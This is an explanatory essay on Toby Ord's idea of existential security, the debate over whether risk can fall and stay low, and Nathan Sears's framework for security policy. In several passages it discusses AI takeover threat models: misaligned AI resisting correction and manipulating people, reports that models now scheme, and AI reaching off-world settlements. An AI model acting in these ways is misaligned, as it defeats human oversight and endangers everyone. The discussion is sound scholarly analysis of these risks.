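# Existential security as the goal of the AI transition

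## What Toby Ord means by existential security

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made it the first goal of a strategy for humanity in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and the term has since spread among people who work on the dangers of advanced AI. The political scientist Nathan Sears used the term differently in 2020, for a security policy framework that aims to protect humankind rather than the state or the individual.

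An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002. The plainest form of existential catastrophe is extinction. The second is an unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation never returns. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gives the example of a ruined environment that keeps people foraging for ever. The third is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues under something like a global totalitarian regime with no way out. All three are permanent, so the Black Death was not an existential catastrophe. Ord recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast episode about his book, that it killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, but civilisation there did not collapse.

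Much of the interest in existential risks comes from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. It holds that future people matter no less than people alive now and that, if things go well, almost everyone who ever lives will live in the future. Ord finds this the most inspiring reason to care about these risks, but he also cites others, including the immediate harm to people alive now and a debt to the generations who built the present world.

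The AI transition is the period in which AI matches and then exceeds human abilities and society adjusts to it. Ord estimates that more of this century's existential risk comes from this transition than from any other source.

### Two strands and three phases

Ord describes existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Reaching it takes two strands of work, which can run at the same time. The first is preserving humanity's potential by surviving the dangers of the next few decades. The second is protecting that potential by building lasting safeguards (norms, institutions, a general resilience to disaster) so that later dangers never become so serious. He compares the first to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. He thinks humanity does not need to foresee every future risk, as long as it takes new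 risks seriously from the moment they appear.

Existential security is the first of three phases in Ord's account. The second is the long reflection, in which a secure humanity works out what future it wants before committing to one. In the third, humanity sets about achieving its potential. Security comes first because later generations can work out what future is best as well as anyone living now, and probably better, but they cannot go back and secure the present century. Ord makes this argument in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview from the week of the book's release.

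Neither term was quite new. William MacAskill, who founded the effective altruism movement with Ord, had used both in September 2018, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. He said the first stage was to reach existential security by reducing extinction risks "down basically to zero", after which society could start to reflect, perhaps for a million years. Ord's version of existential security covers collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, and it does not require zero risk, which he considers an impossible and possibly counterproductive target.

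The long reflection has no fixed length. *Quotes about the long reflection* (Aird, 2020) collects the early descriptions, including MacAskill's picture of ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. Ord told Fitch that it could last for centuries, and he imagines a public conversation that people join if they wish while others get on with their lives. Participants would discuss whether people should alter their own bodies and minds, whether everyone who does so should do it in the same way, and who should govern settlements on other planets. Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, asked whether this would just look like politics, including the tribalism. Ord acknowledged that danger, but he wants the reflection to reach conclusions that people in a thousand years would still accept, a standard that present political discourse falls far below. If some disagreements prove intractable,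 he would settle for the best available compromise.

A reader of Aird's collection raised a harder practical worry about what, short of a totalitarian world government, would stop somebody from acting alone during the reflection. Aird replied that the reflection rules out only actions that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. People could still do minor things and things they were already confident were good. He thought preventing the rest was roughly the same problem as keeping existential risk low for the duration, and nobody has a detailed answer to that. That seems right, and it means the first phase's work of reducing existential risk has to continue through the second.

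### The arithmetic of staying safe

Ord needs both conditions in "low and stays low". If humanity brought existential risk down to 1% per century and held it there, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time *Homo sapiens* has already existed. Given unlimited time, any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe practically certain.

If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, the chance of surviving every century is the product 0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × …, which converges to about 90.46%. Humanity would then have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, however long the future runs. Ord therefore speaks of a risk budget for the whole future, which each generation has to use sparingly.

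If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the chances of catastrophe in each century, given that none has come before, and each is less than 1, then the chance of surviving forever is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. This is above zero if and only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. Misha Yagudin stated this condition in a question thread that Aaron Gertler, a forum moderator, opened for Ord in March 2020. Because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the product is never more than e raised to minus the sum, so it is zero if the sum grows without limit. Conversely, the total risk can never exceed the sum of the separate risks. If that sum is finite, the risks still to come eventually add up to less than 1, which leaves some chance of surviving them. A risk budget makes sense for the same reason, since keeping the sum within the budget keeps the total risk within it too. The risks in Ord's series add up to 10%,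 and the total risk is 9.54%.

Decline alone is not enough. Let the risk in century *t* be 1% divided by *t*, so 1% in the first century, 0.5% in the second, 0.33% in the third. It falls for ever, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, and so survival tends to zero. It does so at a crawl:

| Risk per century | Survive 100 centuries | Survive 10,000 centuries | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
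| Constant 1% | 36.6% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1% divided by *t* | 94.9% | 90.7% | 0 |
| One in six, falling by a tenth each century | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% |

After a million years, the series in which catastrophe is eventually certain still gives a slightly higher chance of survival than Ord's. That chance drops to a half only after roughly 10³⁰ centuries, long after the last stars have gone out. The series in the last row has a finite sum, so survival for ever is possible, but it starts from Ord's own estimate of this century's risk, and most of its total risk falls in the first few centuries. A steady decline from today's level would therefore provide poor security, which is why Ord insists on bringing this century's risk very low first and reducing it gradually from there.

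Ord's wording suggests that the risk has to keep falling indefinitely, but Michael Aird pointed out that it need not if the future is finite. What matters is the total risk over that future. If some insurmountable limit, such as the death of the last stars, arrives in a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1%. But Ord says some stars in the galaxy will still be burning in ten trillion years, and over that period the same constant risk adds up to nearly 10%.

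Giving up advanced technology for good would not bring existential security, because it would return humanity to the old background risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards. Ord puts this total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If it stayed constant, humanity could expect to last about a million years, the span of a typical mammal species. That risk is far too high for the trillion-year futures he has in mind, and only technology could reduce it.

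Ord offers two reasons to hope that the risks could fall in the way the arithmetic requires. First, some work done now, such as building institutions that watch for existential risks, lowers the risk in many later centuries, so constant effort could make the risk keep falling. Second, the number of new dangers may be limited if technology eventually reaches a ceiling. Ord's strategy depends heavily on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is unusually high now but will become permanently very low if humanity survives this period. The name comes from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan.

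A reviewer in The New York Review of Books saw a problem in the same calculation. If each century is worth a fixed amount V and the risk stays at one in six per century, the expected future is worth 6V. Halving the risk raises that to 12V, and halving it again raises it to 24V. Each halving is worth more than the last, so a generation that weighed the future at its full value would find that the more it sacrificed, the more it had to sacrifice. Ord's own proposals are modest (he would like the world to spend as much on these risks as it does on ice cream), but the reviewer has a point that his reasoning sets no limit on the sacrifice.

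### A dictatorship with nothing left to fear

A stable world dictatorship that had disarmed every rival, watched every laboratory and faced no further danger would have almost no future existential risk. On a quick reading of Ord's phrase "existential security", it would be the safest possible society.

A world under a regime that nobody can ever undo is not secure in Ord's sense, because the existential catastrophe has already happened. The remaining risk is low only because humanity has already lost its potential. Ord's definition therefore requires that this potential be intact, as well as that risk be low. Aird's paraphrase includes both conditions, describing a state of low total risk in which humanity's potential is "preserved and protected". If the regime were certain to collapse after some centuries, it would not count as an existential catastrophe, because Ord's test is whether recovery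 is possible. That could be very hard to tell for people living under the regime.

The pursuit of safety could itself lead to an existential catastrophe. A questioner in Gertler's thread asked Ord whether the measures needed for existential security, such as much stronger global policing, might prevent a long reflection, either through permanent totalitarianism or by locking in extreme caution and stifling free thought. By Ord's definition, a safeguard that did this would be such a catastrophe, whatever else it prevented.

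Ord's definition of existential catastrophe excludes some slow failures. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Koehler asked about a humanity that survives but makes the wrong choice about what to do with its future. Ord answered that he would not count this as an existential catastrophe if people could have turned back at any time and never did. He would call it a gradual failure to achieve humanity's potential rather than the destruction of that potential. He concedes that a definition covering such cases would be nicer in some ways, but he wants to keep to relatively sharp moments of loss, which call for different methods of study. Existential security therefore guarantees very little about how good the future turns out to be. MacAskill's later notion of viatopia, a state of society able to steer itself towards a near-best outcome, is meant to be a more demanding goal.

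### AI in Ord's estimates, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want, at one in ten. His figure for engineered pandemics was one in thirty, and for nuclear war and climate change it was one in a thousand each. These are considered guesses, rounded, and they cover collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. People often quote them as odds of extinction alone. In May, the Australian Treasury (2026) published a minister's speech that gave one in six as Ord's figure for human extinction.

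Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI combines a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century with a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. He put the chance of surviving the transition with that control intact at 80%. He argued that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because of their mental abilities, so a system that surpassed those abilities could gain similar control over humans. Human values are too complex to write down as a goal, and a capable system with slightly wrong goals would have reason to resist correction. It could do this by manipulating people, without needing robots. Ord ranked AI first among the risks, although he called the case for it the most speculative of any major risk in the book.

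The 10% risk uses a large amount of the risk budget at once. If the danger lies in the passage to smarter-than-human AI, humanity faces it only once, and the total risk over all centuries can still be finite. But 10% equals the total risk over all time in Ord's declining series.

*The Precipice Revisited*, from February 2024, updated Ord's figures. None had moved far. Climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. When he wrote the book, the leading AI systems were game-playing agents that learned to win and had no knowledge of human values. Language models had since replaced them. These were not inherently agents, and they had been trained on so much human writing that Ord thought the challenge had shifted from informing them about ethics to making them care about it. However, the largest companies on Earth were now in a race that he feared would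 push laboratories into riskier releases. Government attention had improved dramatically, but he judged that the world as a whole was still mainly responding to immediate threats, and that the norms and treaties needed to keep later risks down might take decades.

Ord's earlier comfort about agents has not held up. According to the episode summary in Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he described language models that now pursue goals and even scheme, and attributed this change to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

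Ord's most recent long statement is a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He defines transformative AI as systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the pace of science, so the date is also his deadline for solving alignment. He thinks AI that improves itself will probably not cause an explosive jump in ability, but he considers such a jump a credible possibility. Even a milder speed-up could let capabilities outpace safety work or pass a flaw from one generation of models to the next.

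Ord's policy views have changed considerably. In 2020 he told the Future of Life Institute that slowing technological progress was extremely difficult in practice and that he did not recommend trying. He now wants a moratorium on superintelligence, lasting until society finds a compelling case for lifting it, and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China. The two positions are, strictly speaking, compatible, since the earlier remark concerned technology in general, not one technology in particular, but their emphasis is very different. He argues that humanity has established neither the safety nor the legitimacy it would need to build superintelligence, and that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to some 80 million expected deaths.

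Ord admits that a moratorium could backfire, for example by leaving many developers just below the threshold, ready to race once the moratorium ends. His optimism rests largely on norms. He told Wiblin that hardly anyone clones humans because researchers mostly do not want to, not because inspectors watch every laboratory. Such norms and treaties are part of what the book called protecting humanity's potential. Ord now wants some of them in place before the AI transition is over, because afterwards may be too late.

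### Would aligned AI make the long reflection needless?

The three phases seem to assume that humans will do the reflecting. A commenter in Gertler's thread objected that this is hard to reconcile with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the whole range of thinking. The commenter argued that once an AGI aligned with human values exists, people will have little left to work out, and any remaining reflection will go too fast with a superintelligence's help to be called long. Most of the thinking about values would have to come before the AGI, since its makers must align it to something. The commenter found no explanation in *The Precipice* of how the reflection and AGI fit together.

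Ord did not reply in writing. He answered about ten other questions from the thread on video and left this one out.

The point about speed does little to weaken Ord's position. He has said that the reflection should take as long as it needs to, and he used centuries only as an illustration. Some researchers now take seriously a reflection of a few weeks in which fast AI systems do most of the thinking, and they consider calendar time the wrong way to measure it.

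MacAskill comes closest to answering whether people would still need to reflect at all, though he was speaking two years before the objection was made. He imagined obedient AI systems running the economy and people telling them to work out what is right and then do it. In his conversation with the Future of Life Institute, he called that reckless, even though he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths for such systems to find. He would have AI offer arguments, and perhaps new experiences that bear on moral questions, while people keep the final judgement and hand it over gradually, if at all. His reason is that people have made serious moral errors before. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and an AI aligned with the values of Aristotle's Athens would have defended it too.

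This is a good reply to anyone who thinks alignment settles the question of values, but a weaker one to the commenter's point about order. Someone has to decide what the first very capable systems will aim at and whom they will obey, and on Ord's timetable that probably happens well before humanity is secure. His plan still works if those early choices can be revised. Otherwise, a few companies will have hurriedly settled the questions meant for the long reflection. Ord's 2026 demand that most of the world seriously consider superintelligence before anyone builds it looks like a partial concession, since it moves some of the reflection into the first phase.

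## Whether existential risk can fall and stay low

*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) divides the time of perils hypothesis into two claims about extinction risk: that it is higher now than ever before, and that it will fall drastically and permanently if humanity lasts a few more centuries. The same division works for existential risk as a whole.

Few people who study these risks dispute the first claim. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been even 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion, so if the risk is now anywhere near Ord's one in six, it has probably risen recently. The second claim is harder to defend. The philosopher David Thorstad, its main critic, notes that people usually think the risk is high because new technologies have given humanity the power to destroy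 itself. Later technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising unless people get much better at managing what they invent.

### What it is worth to survive one century

Thorstad set out to show how much depends on the second claim, first in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and then in a journal article, *High risk, low reward* (2023). His argument starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, though Adamczewski has since said that the credit belongs to Ord.

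In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk, r. All catastrophes are extinctions, so nothing of value comes after one. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, this value is 4v, and at 0.1% it is 999v.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

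The r cancels out because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but also shortens the future that survivors can expect, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. Even eliminating it gains only v, the value of one century. This is awkward for anyone who believes both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

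Thorstad tried changing the model in ways that make reducing risk more valuable. With r at 20%, cutting this century's risk by 10% gains 0.1v in the basic version. The gain rises to 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, and to 4.5v if value grows with the square of time. If value stays constant but the action cuts risk by 10% in every century, the gain is about 0.56v. In all three variants, the gain is smaller when the starting risk is higher.

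A reader of an online version of the argument objected that value could grow much faster than this. A civilisation that used a large share of the Sun's energy might be worth a billion times the present one. If that jump came next century, a 10% cut in this century's risk would gain about 80 million v, even if the risk stayed at 20% for ever. Thorstad doubts that expansion will be so quick, citing projections of a shrinking population. Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that reducing risk is valuable. Humanity would still expect to last only a few centuries, which is far short of existential security.

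The time of perils hypothesis changes the result in a different way. Let the perils last N centuries at risk r, after which the risk drops to a lower constant level s. The gain from the same action becomes

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is the gain during the perils and never exceeds fv. The second is the extra chance of getting through them, multiplied by the value of the safe future. With r at 20% and f at 10%, it works out as follows:

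| Length of the perils | Risk then falls to 1% | Risk then falls to 0.1% | Risk then falls to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Risk therefore has to fall soon and very far. A fall from 20% to 1% per century would be an enormous achievement, but it would bring the gain only to 2v. Ord estimates natural risk alone at 0.01% per century, so to reach that level humanity would have to remove practically all the risk it creates. Delay reduces the gain because humanity must first survive the high-risk period, and its chance of surviving ten centuries at 20% is about 11%. If the later risk kept falling, as in Ord's declining series, the safe future would be worth even more.

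### Wisdom and world government

Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser. He compares humanity to a very young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence and patience, which a civilisation might have even if most of its members do not. Thorstad objects that Ord gives little reason to expect this growth and does not explain how it would make risk fall quickly and steeply.

Thorstad looks at two of the virtues, unity and patience. A united humanity would care about everyone's survival, whereas a national government cares mainly about its own citizens. But the largest countries already contain a large share of the world's people (China has about 17%), so he estimates that unity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to those in charge. Even if the risk fell in the same proportion, from 20% to 1%, the gain in the table would be only 2v. A more patient humanity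 might give future generations a formal voice through citizens' assemblies or special commissioners, but voters might well reject a government much more patient than they are.

Jebari and Adler think that Thorstad's calculation about unity overlooks the main benefit of a world system of governance, which would be to end the rivalry between great powers. Such a system would have global institutions with enough accepted authority to settle disputes and make war between states much less likely. It could be a world state or something closer to the European Union. Ending the rivalry would help even if leaders cared no more about extinction than they do now, because states in an arms race neglect safety. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a huge bioweapons programme that accidentally released anthrax in 1979. A world system could also stop countries from leaving costly precautions to others, and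 it could provide the trust needed for projects that are dangerous if a single state controls them, such as deflecting asteroids.

This is a good answer to the twentyfold limit, but it works only if such a system arises and lasts. Jebari and Adler cite several schools of international relations that predict one. Some realists, who see states as driven by the need for security, expected nuclear weapons to force states under a common power. Alexander Wendt argues that people's struggle for recognition as equals will end in a world state, and guesses this will take about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to reinforce one another. Jebari and Adler add that global trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. Fifty years of growing trade is weak evidence about the next few centuries. John Mearsheimer, another realist, thinks states will never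 give up their sovereignty peacefully.

The evidence that the system would be permanent is weaker still, because it is mostly the same theorists' belief that their preferred arrangement is stable. Jebari and Adler conclude only that the following centuries, and perhaps millennia, are likely to be survivable, and do not claim to have shown that civilisation could last a billion years. They also count only extinction, so a permanent world tyranny could satisfy their version of the hypothesis, even though it would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

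### Wealth, and running out of inventions

Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner among the best for the hypothesis. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions, this drives risk towards zero fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Risk then follows a curve like the one economists have proposed for pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich.

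Thorstad's main objection is that the largest risks on Ord's list, AI and engineered pandemics, come from new technology and not from consumption. If the model is changed to reflect this, Aschenbrenner's proof no longer applies. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it. Aschenbrenner's model also assumes that society spends the optimal amount on safety, which it currently does not. Safety benefits everyone, so each country would rather let others pay for it.

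The technological ceiling that Ord hopes for would prevent new dangers, but it would not remove existing ones. Once someone knows how to make a lethal pathogen, every later generation has to stop others from making it. The risk could therefore stay constant even after there are no new technologies left to discover.

### Space settlement

A catastrophe on one planet would not necessarily affect another. Suppose humanity had ten settlements, each with an independent 20% chance of being destroyed in a given century. The chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. But if there were also a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroyed every settlement at once, adding more settlements could not bring the total risk below 1%.

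Most of the risk that worries Ord may be shared across planets. He thinks a misaligned AI that affected one planet would probably affect them all. Thorstad agrees that settlements would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but by Ord's figures those account for a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take over Earth would fail against a few colonists on Mars. Greater distances might give more protection, but settling other stars would take many millennia.

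Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) defends settlement against this criticism. A harmful program or ideology sent by radio can do damage only if somebody receives it. Some settlers would leave Earth to escape its culture or to preserve humanity, and Rendall expects a few of them to cut off contact and guard against anyone restoring it. Humanity could have a long future even if only a minority survived. War between distant settlements would also be slow and mostly pointless.

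Rendall's readers pointed out that an AI could reach a settlement without anyone there picking up a signal. It could send a probe, which is much easier than sending colonists, and a settlement on a hostile planet would be more fragile than Earth. Rendall replied that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers. One reader answered that a motive for killing everyone on Earth, such as wanting all available matter for computers, would apply elsewhere too. Another feared that each new settlement would be another place where someone might invent a weapon that could destroy all the others. On balance, isolated settlements could preserve some people through disasters that killed everyone on Earth, but they would probably come too late to end the perils, and they offer the least protection against AI, the risk that Ord ranks highest.

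### Aligned AI as a lasting protection

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks the time of perils will probably end within a few centuries because several technologies will work together. His list, in the online wiki entry *Duration of the time of perils*, begins with wealth and technology that make people immune to natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological attacks. Countries outside a nuclear war could survive the resulting nuclear winter, and local production would let industry regrow. Shulman also lists space settlement, aligned AI and the ability to keep policies stable for a very long time.

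Most of these deal with particular, known dangers. Aligned AI and stable policies could also deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet, so a permanent fall in risk depends mainly on them. Thorstad left AI out of the journal article because he thought it raised too many difficult questions for one paper. In the online version, he concluded that the arguments not involving AI were too weak, which made it more important to find out whether the AI argument was right.

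Aligned AI systems could lower later risk by finding and stopping misaligned ones, designing defences against pathogens faster than attackers design new pathogens, and enforcing agreements. Shulman imagines AI police systems upholding a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. Exact copying, with each copy checked against the original, could keep their software from changing the way human institutions do as members retire and die. If such systems arrive this century, the period of high risk could be short, as the arithmetic requires.

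The research organisation Rethink Priorities examined this argument in a report by David Bernard, who broke it into 18 premises. Five of them say what must be true for the protection to work and last:

- Aligned AI can deal with every other existential risk. Bernard doubts that it could prevent every supervolcano or great-power war, and making a system safe might mean making it less capable.
- It can stop any misaligned AI that somebody builds later. A dominant aligned system would probably manage this, but it is unclear how much freedom people would have to give up.
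- It stays aligned indefinitely, through every new version and every attempt to tamper with it.
- No bad actor ever controls it. An AI that does whatever its developers intend is only as safe as those developers.
- No unknown danger destroys humanity before the AI can respond.

The third condition is especially demanding. If the protecting AI had a 1% chance per century of failing in a way that destroyed humanity's potential, the total risk could not fall below 1% per century, and the gain in Thorstad's model would be about 2v at most. A gain of 200v would require a chance of failure below one in 10,000 per century. Several systems monitoring one another might achieve this more easily than a single system, but they would have to be independent, and copies of one model would probably share its flaws.

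Bernard assigns no probabilities to the individual premises but thinks a low credence in the whole argument is reasonable, perhaps below 1%. That figure is not the chance that risk will fall, because seven of the 18 premises concern other matters, such as whether animals and digital minds will have good lives and whether a larger number of happy people makes the world better. Somebody could reject all seven and still expect risk to fall. Meeting one of the five conditions for protection also makes the others more likely, since an AI capable of stopping engineered pandemics would be more likely to stop a hostile AI. Even if the conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance, all five would hold about a third of the time. Shulman puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50%. Nobody has good evidence for a precise figure, but AI seems the only proposed cause that could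 work quickly enough and against a wide enough range of threats.

### Using AI before it is all-powerful

Less capable systems could help earlier. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes three groups of applications. The first, which includes forecasting tools, fact-checkers and systems that assist with moral philosophy, would help people understand what is coming. The second would help them cooperate. For example, an AI could search for agreements that suit every party without revealing their secrets, or act as an arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak. The third would target particular risks by automating AI safety research, strengthening information security and screening orders for synthetic DNA that could be used to make a pandemic virus.

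Companies will build many of these tools anyway, but Forethought argues that having them even a few months sooner could matter. AI abilities are changing so quickly that this might bring a defence into use before the threat it is meant to stop. People could collect specialised training data, create tests that let developers measure progress, persuade AI companies to set aside computing power, and prepare institutions to adopt the tools. Much of this can be done without others' agreement, unlike delaying a dangerous system. Forethought recommended that about 30% of people working on existential risk move into this area at once, and thought more than half might eventually do so.

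The proposal is more convincing as a way to get through the next few decades than as a way to keep risk low afterwards. Better forecasts and faster safety research reduce this century's danger. The tools for verifying and enforcing treaties come closest to a permanent safeguard of any on the list, but they are also among the most dangerous. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group seize power and keep it. Tools that make commitments binding could encourage people to extort others with credible threats, or could lock in a choice before humanity is wise enough to make it.

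### How much a small chance is worth

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply to Thorstad that they do not need to be confident in it. If they give 1% credence to risk falling to 0.01% per century after this one, and 99% to constant risk, the expected gain from a 10% cut is 0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v. This is 21 times the gain under constant risk alone. If the later risk were one in a hundred million per century, a credence of one in a million would give the same result. The reply does require some credence that risk will fall. Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk does not change the expected gain, because the gain is fv at every level.

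Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk can have enormous expected value even on a small credence in the hypothesis that the risk will soon fall and stay low. But he argued in an online discussion that a small credence still weakens the case. A credence of one in 100,000 makes the value 100,000 times smaller, and doubts about ethics or about whether the future will be good reduce it further. He also thinks the credence could be very small. Under the hypothesis, existential risk has recently risen, will soon drop to almost nothing and will then stay there for ever. Few things in nature behave like that, so without a specific argument he might give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million.

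That seems much too low. As another participant observed, the risk must have been small for most of human history, so a high risk today is already unusual. It might stay high, return to its old level or swing up and down, and there is no obvious reason to think a return is a million times less likely than the alternatives. Shulman's list and the AI argument give at least some of the specific reasons that Thorstad asks for.

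He is more convincing when he says that it matters how the risk falls. The risk might drop to a very low level but occasionally rise again, when a new weapon appears or a reckless leader takes power. Suppose it falls to 0.01% after this century, but each later century has a 1% chance of being as dangerous as this one. The average risk is then about 0.21% per century, and the gain from a 10% cut today drops from 200v to about 9.5v. Safeguards that hold in 99 centuries out of 100 would therefore lose most of the value expected under the hypothesis. Any safeguards built during the AI transition would also have to work in the rare centuries when somebody is trying hard to break them.

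## Nathan Sears's proposal to make humanity the object of security policy

Most safeguards that could keep existential risk low depend on governments, and the most powerful governments are rivals. Nathan Sears studied why they so seldom act together against dangers that would kill everyone, including their own citizens. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a framework for security policy whose purpose is the survival of humankind. Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), in *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*, call the paper the most cited article in its journal's series for early-career researchers. His doctoral dissertation added a theory of why states fail to protect humankind. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022 and died in a fire in Montreal five months later.

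### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Sears built on securitization theory, which Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed in the 1990s. Securitization starts when somebody with enough authority, often a political leader, declares that something threatens the survival of a valued object, usually the state. That person then calls for extraordinary measures, outside the normal rules of politics, to protect it. An audience, such as a parliament or the public, has to accept this. If it does, the measures become legitimate and the issue takes precedence over others. If it does not, the attempt, which the theory calls a securitizing move, has failed.

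The size of a danger does not determine whether people accept it as a threat to survival. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) imagines a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Hardly anyone would expect the neighbour to bomb it. But if the first country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would become a real possibility. The facts affect how easily leaders can present something as a threat to survival, but leaders still have to persuade an audience.

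In 2009 Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritization for the same process on a scale above the state. The valued object might be a religion, the "free world" or, in the cases that interested Sears, all of humanity.

### Three frameworks for security policy

Governments and international bodies already had two frameworks. National security protects the state, while human security, which the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, protects individuals. Sears's proposal differs from the usual versions of both:

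| | National security | Human security | Sears's existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | The state | Individual people | Humankind |
| Against | Mainly attack by other states or armed groups | Hunger, disease, violence and repression | Human-made threats that could cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation |
| By means of | Military force, deterrence and alliances | Development, aid and human rights | A broad range of capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience |
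| Main actors | National governments and armed forces | Governments, international bodies and charities | States and global political institutions |
| Period | Usually years | People's lifetimes | Many generations |

Sears found both older frameworks inadequate. Human security covers the dangers people face in daily life, so a government could do very well by that standard while neglecting a rare event that would kill everyone.

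Sears thought the national security framework could make things worse because it treats another state as the threat and greater strength as the remedy. When the danger comes from a technology, each state responds by building more of it, and restraint looks like weakness. The United States began the Manhattan Project because it feared a German atomic bomb, but continued after Germany surrendered. Deogin expects the same with AI, with leaders racing even without a serious competitor once they believe their country's survival depends on being ahead. A national programme would also be secret, which would make its safety harder to question.

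Ord uses "existential security" to mean a state of the world, whereas Sears uses it to mean a way of framing policy. A government could adopt Sears's framework without reducing existential risk, and the risk could fall for reasons unrelated to security policy, such as a technical advance in AI alignment. Sears's framework also leaves out natural hazards and permanent dystopia, both of which Ord includes.

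### Why the great powers fail to act

No world authority can both speak for humanity and carry out the measures it calls for. Sears concluded that whether anyone protects humanity as a whole depends on whether the great powers agree to do so. He also proposed redefining a great power as a state that could destroy humanity. Of the eight countries he assessed on nuclear war, climate change and AI, only the United States, Russia and China qualified. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, his Cambridge colleague Belfield (2023) notes that this work prompted further research on who creates existential risk and in whose interest.

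In the dissertation, two accounts of a danger compete for leaders' attention. In the first, it threatens humanity, and states must restrain themselves. In the second, it threatens the nation, or offers it an advantage, and the nation must get ahead. If the second prevails among the great powers, fear of one another outweighs fear of the common danger. Three variables determine which account wins:

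- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how much influence the people promoting each account have at home, and what interests they have
- what political leaders believe about the threat

Sears used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases where someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do too little to reduce the danger.

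Sears's three main cases were the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI (from 2014). The attempt to control atomic energy ended with the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The distribution of power was extremely unstable because the United States had a nuclear monopoly that the Soviet Union was determined to end.

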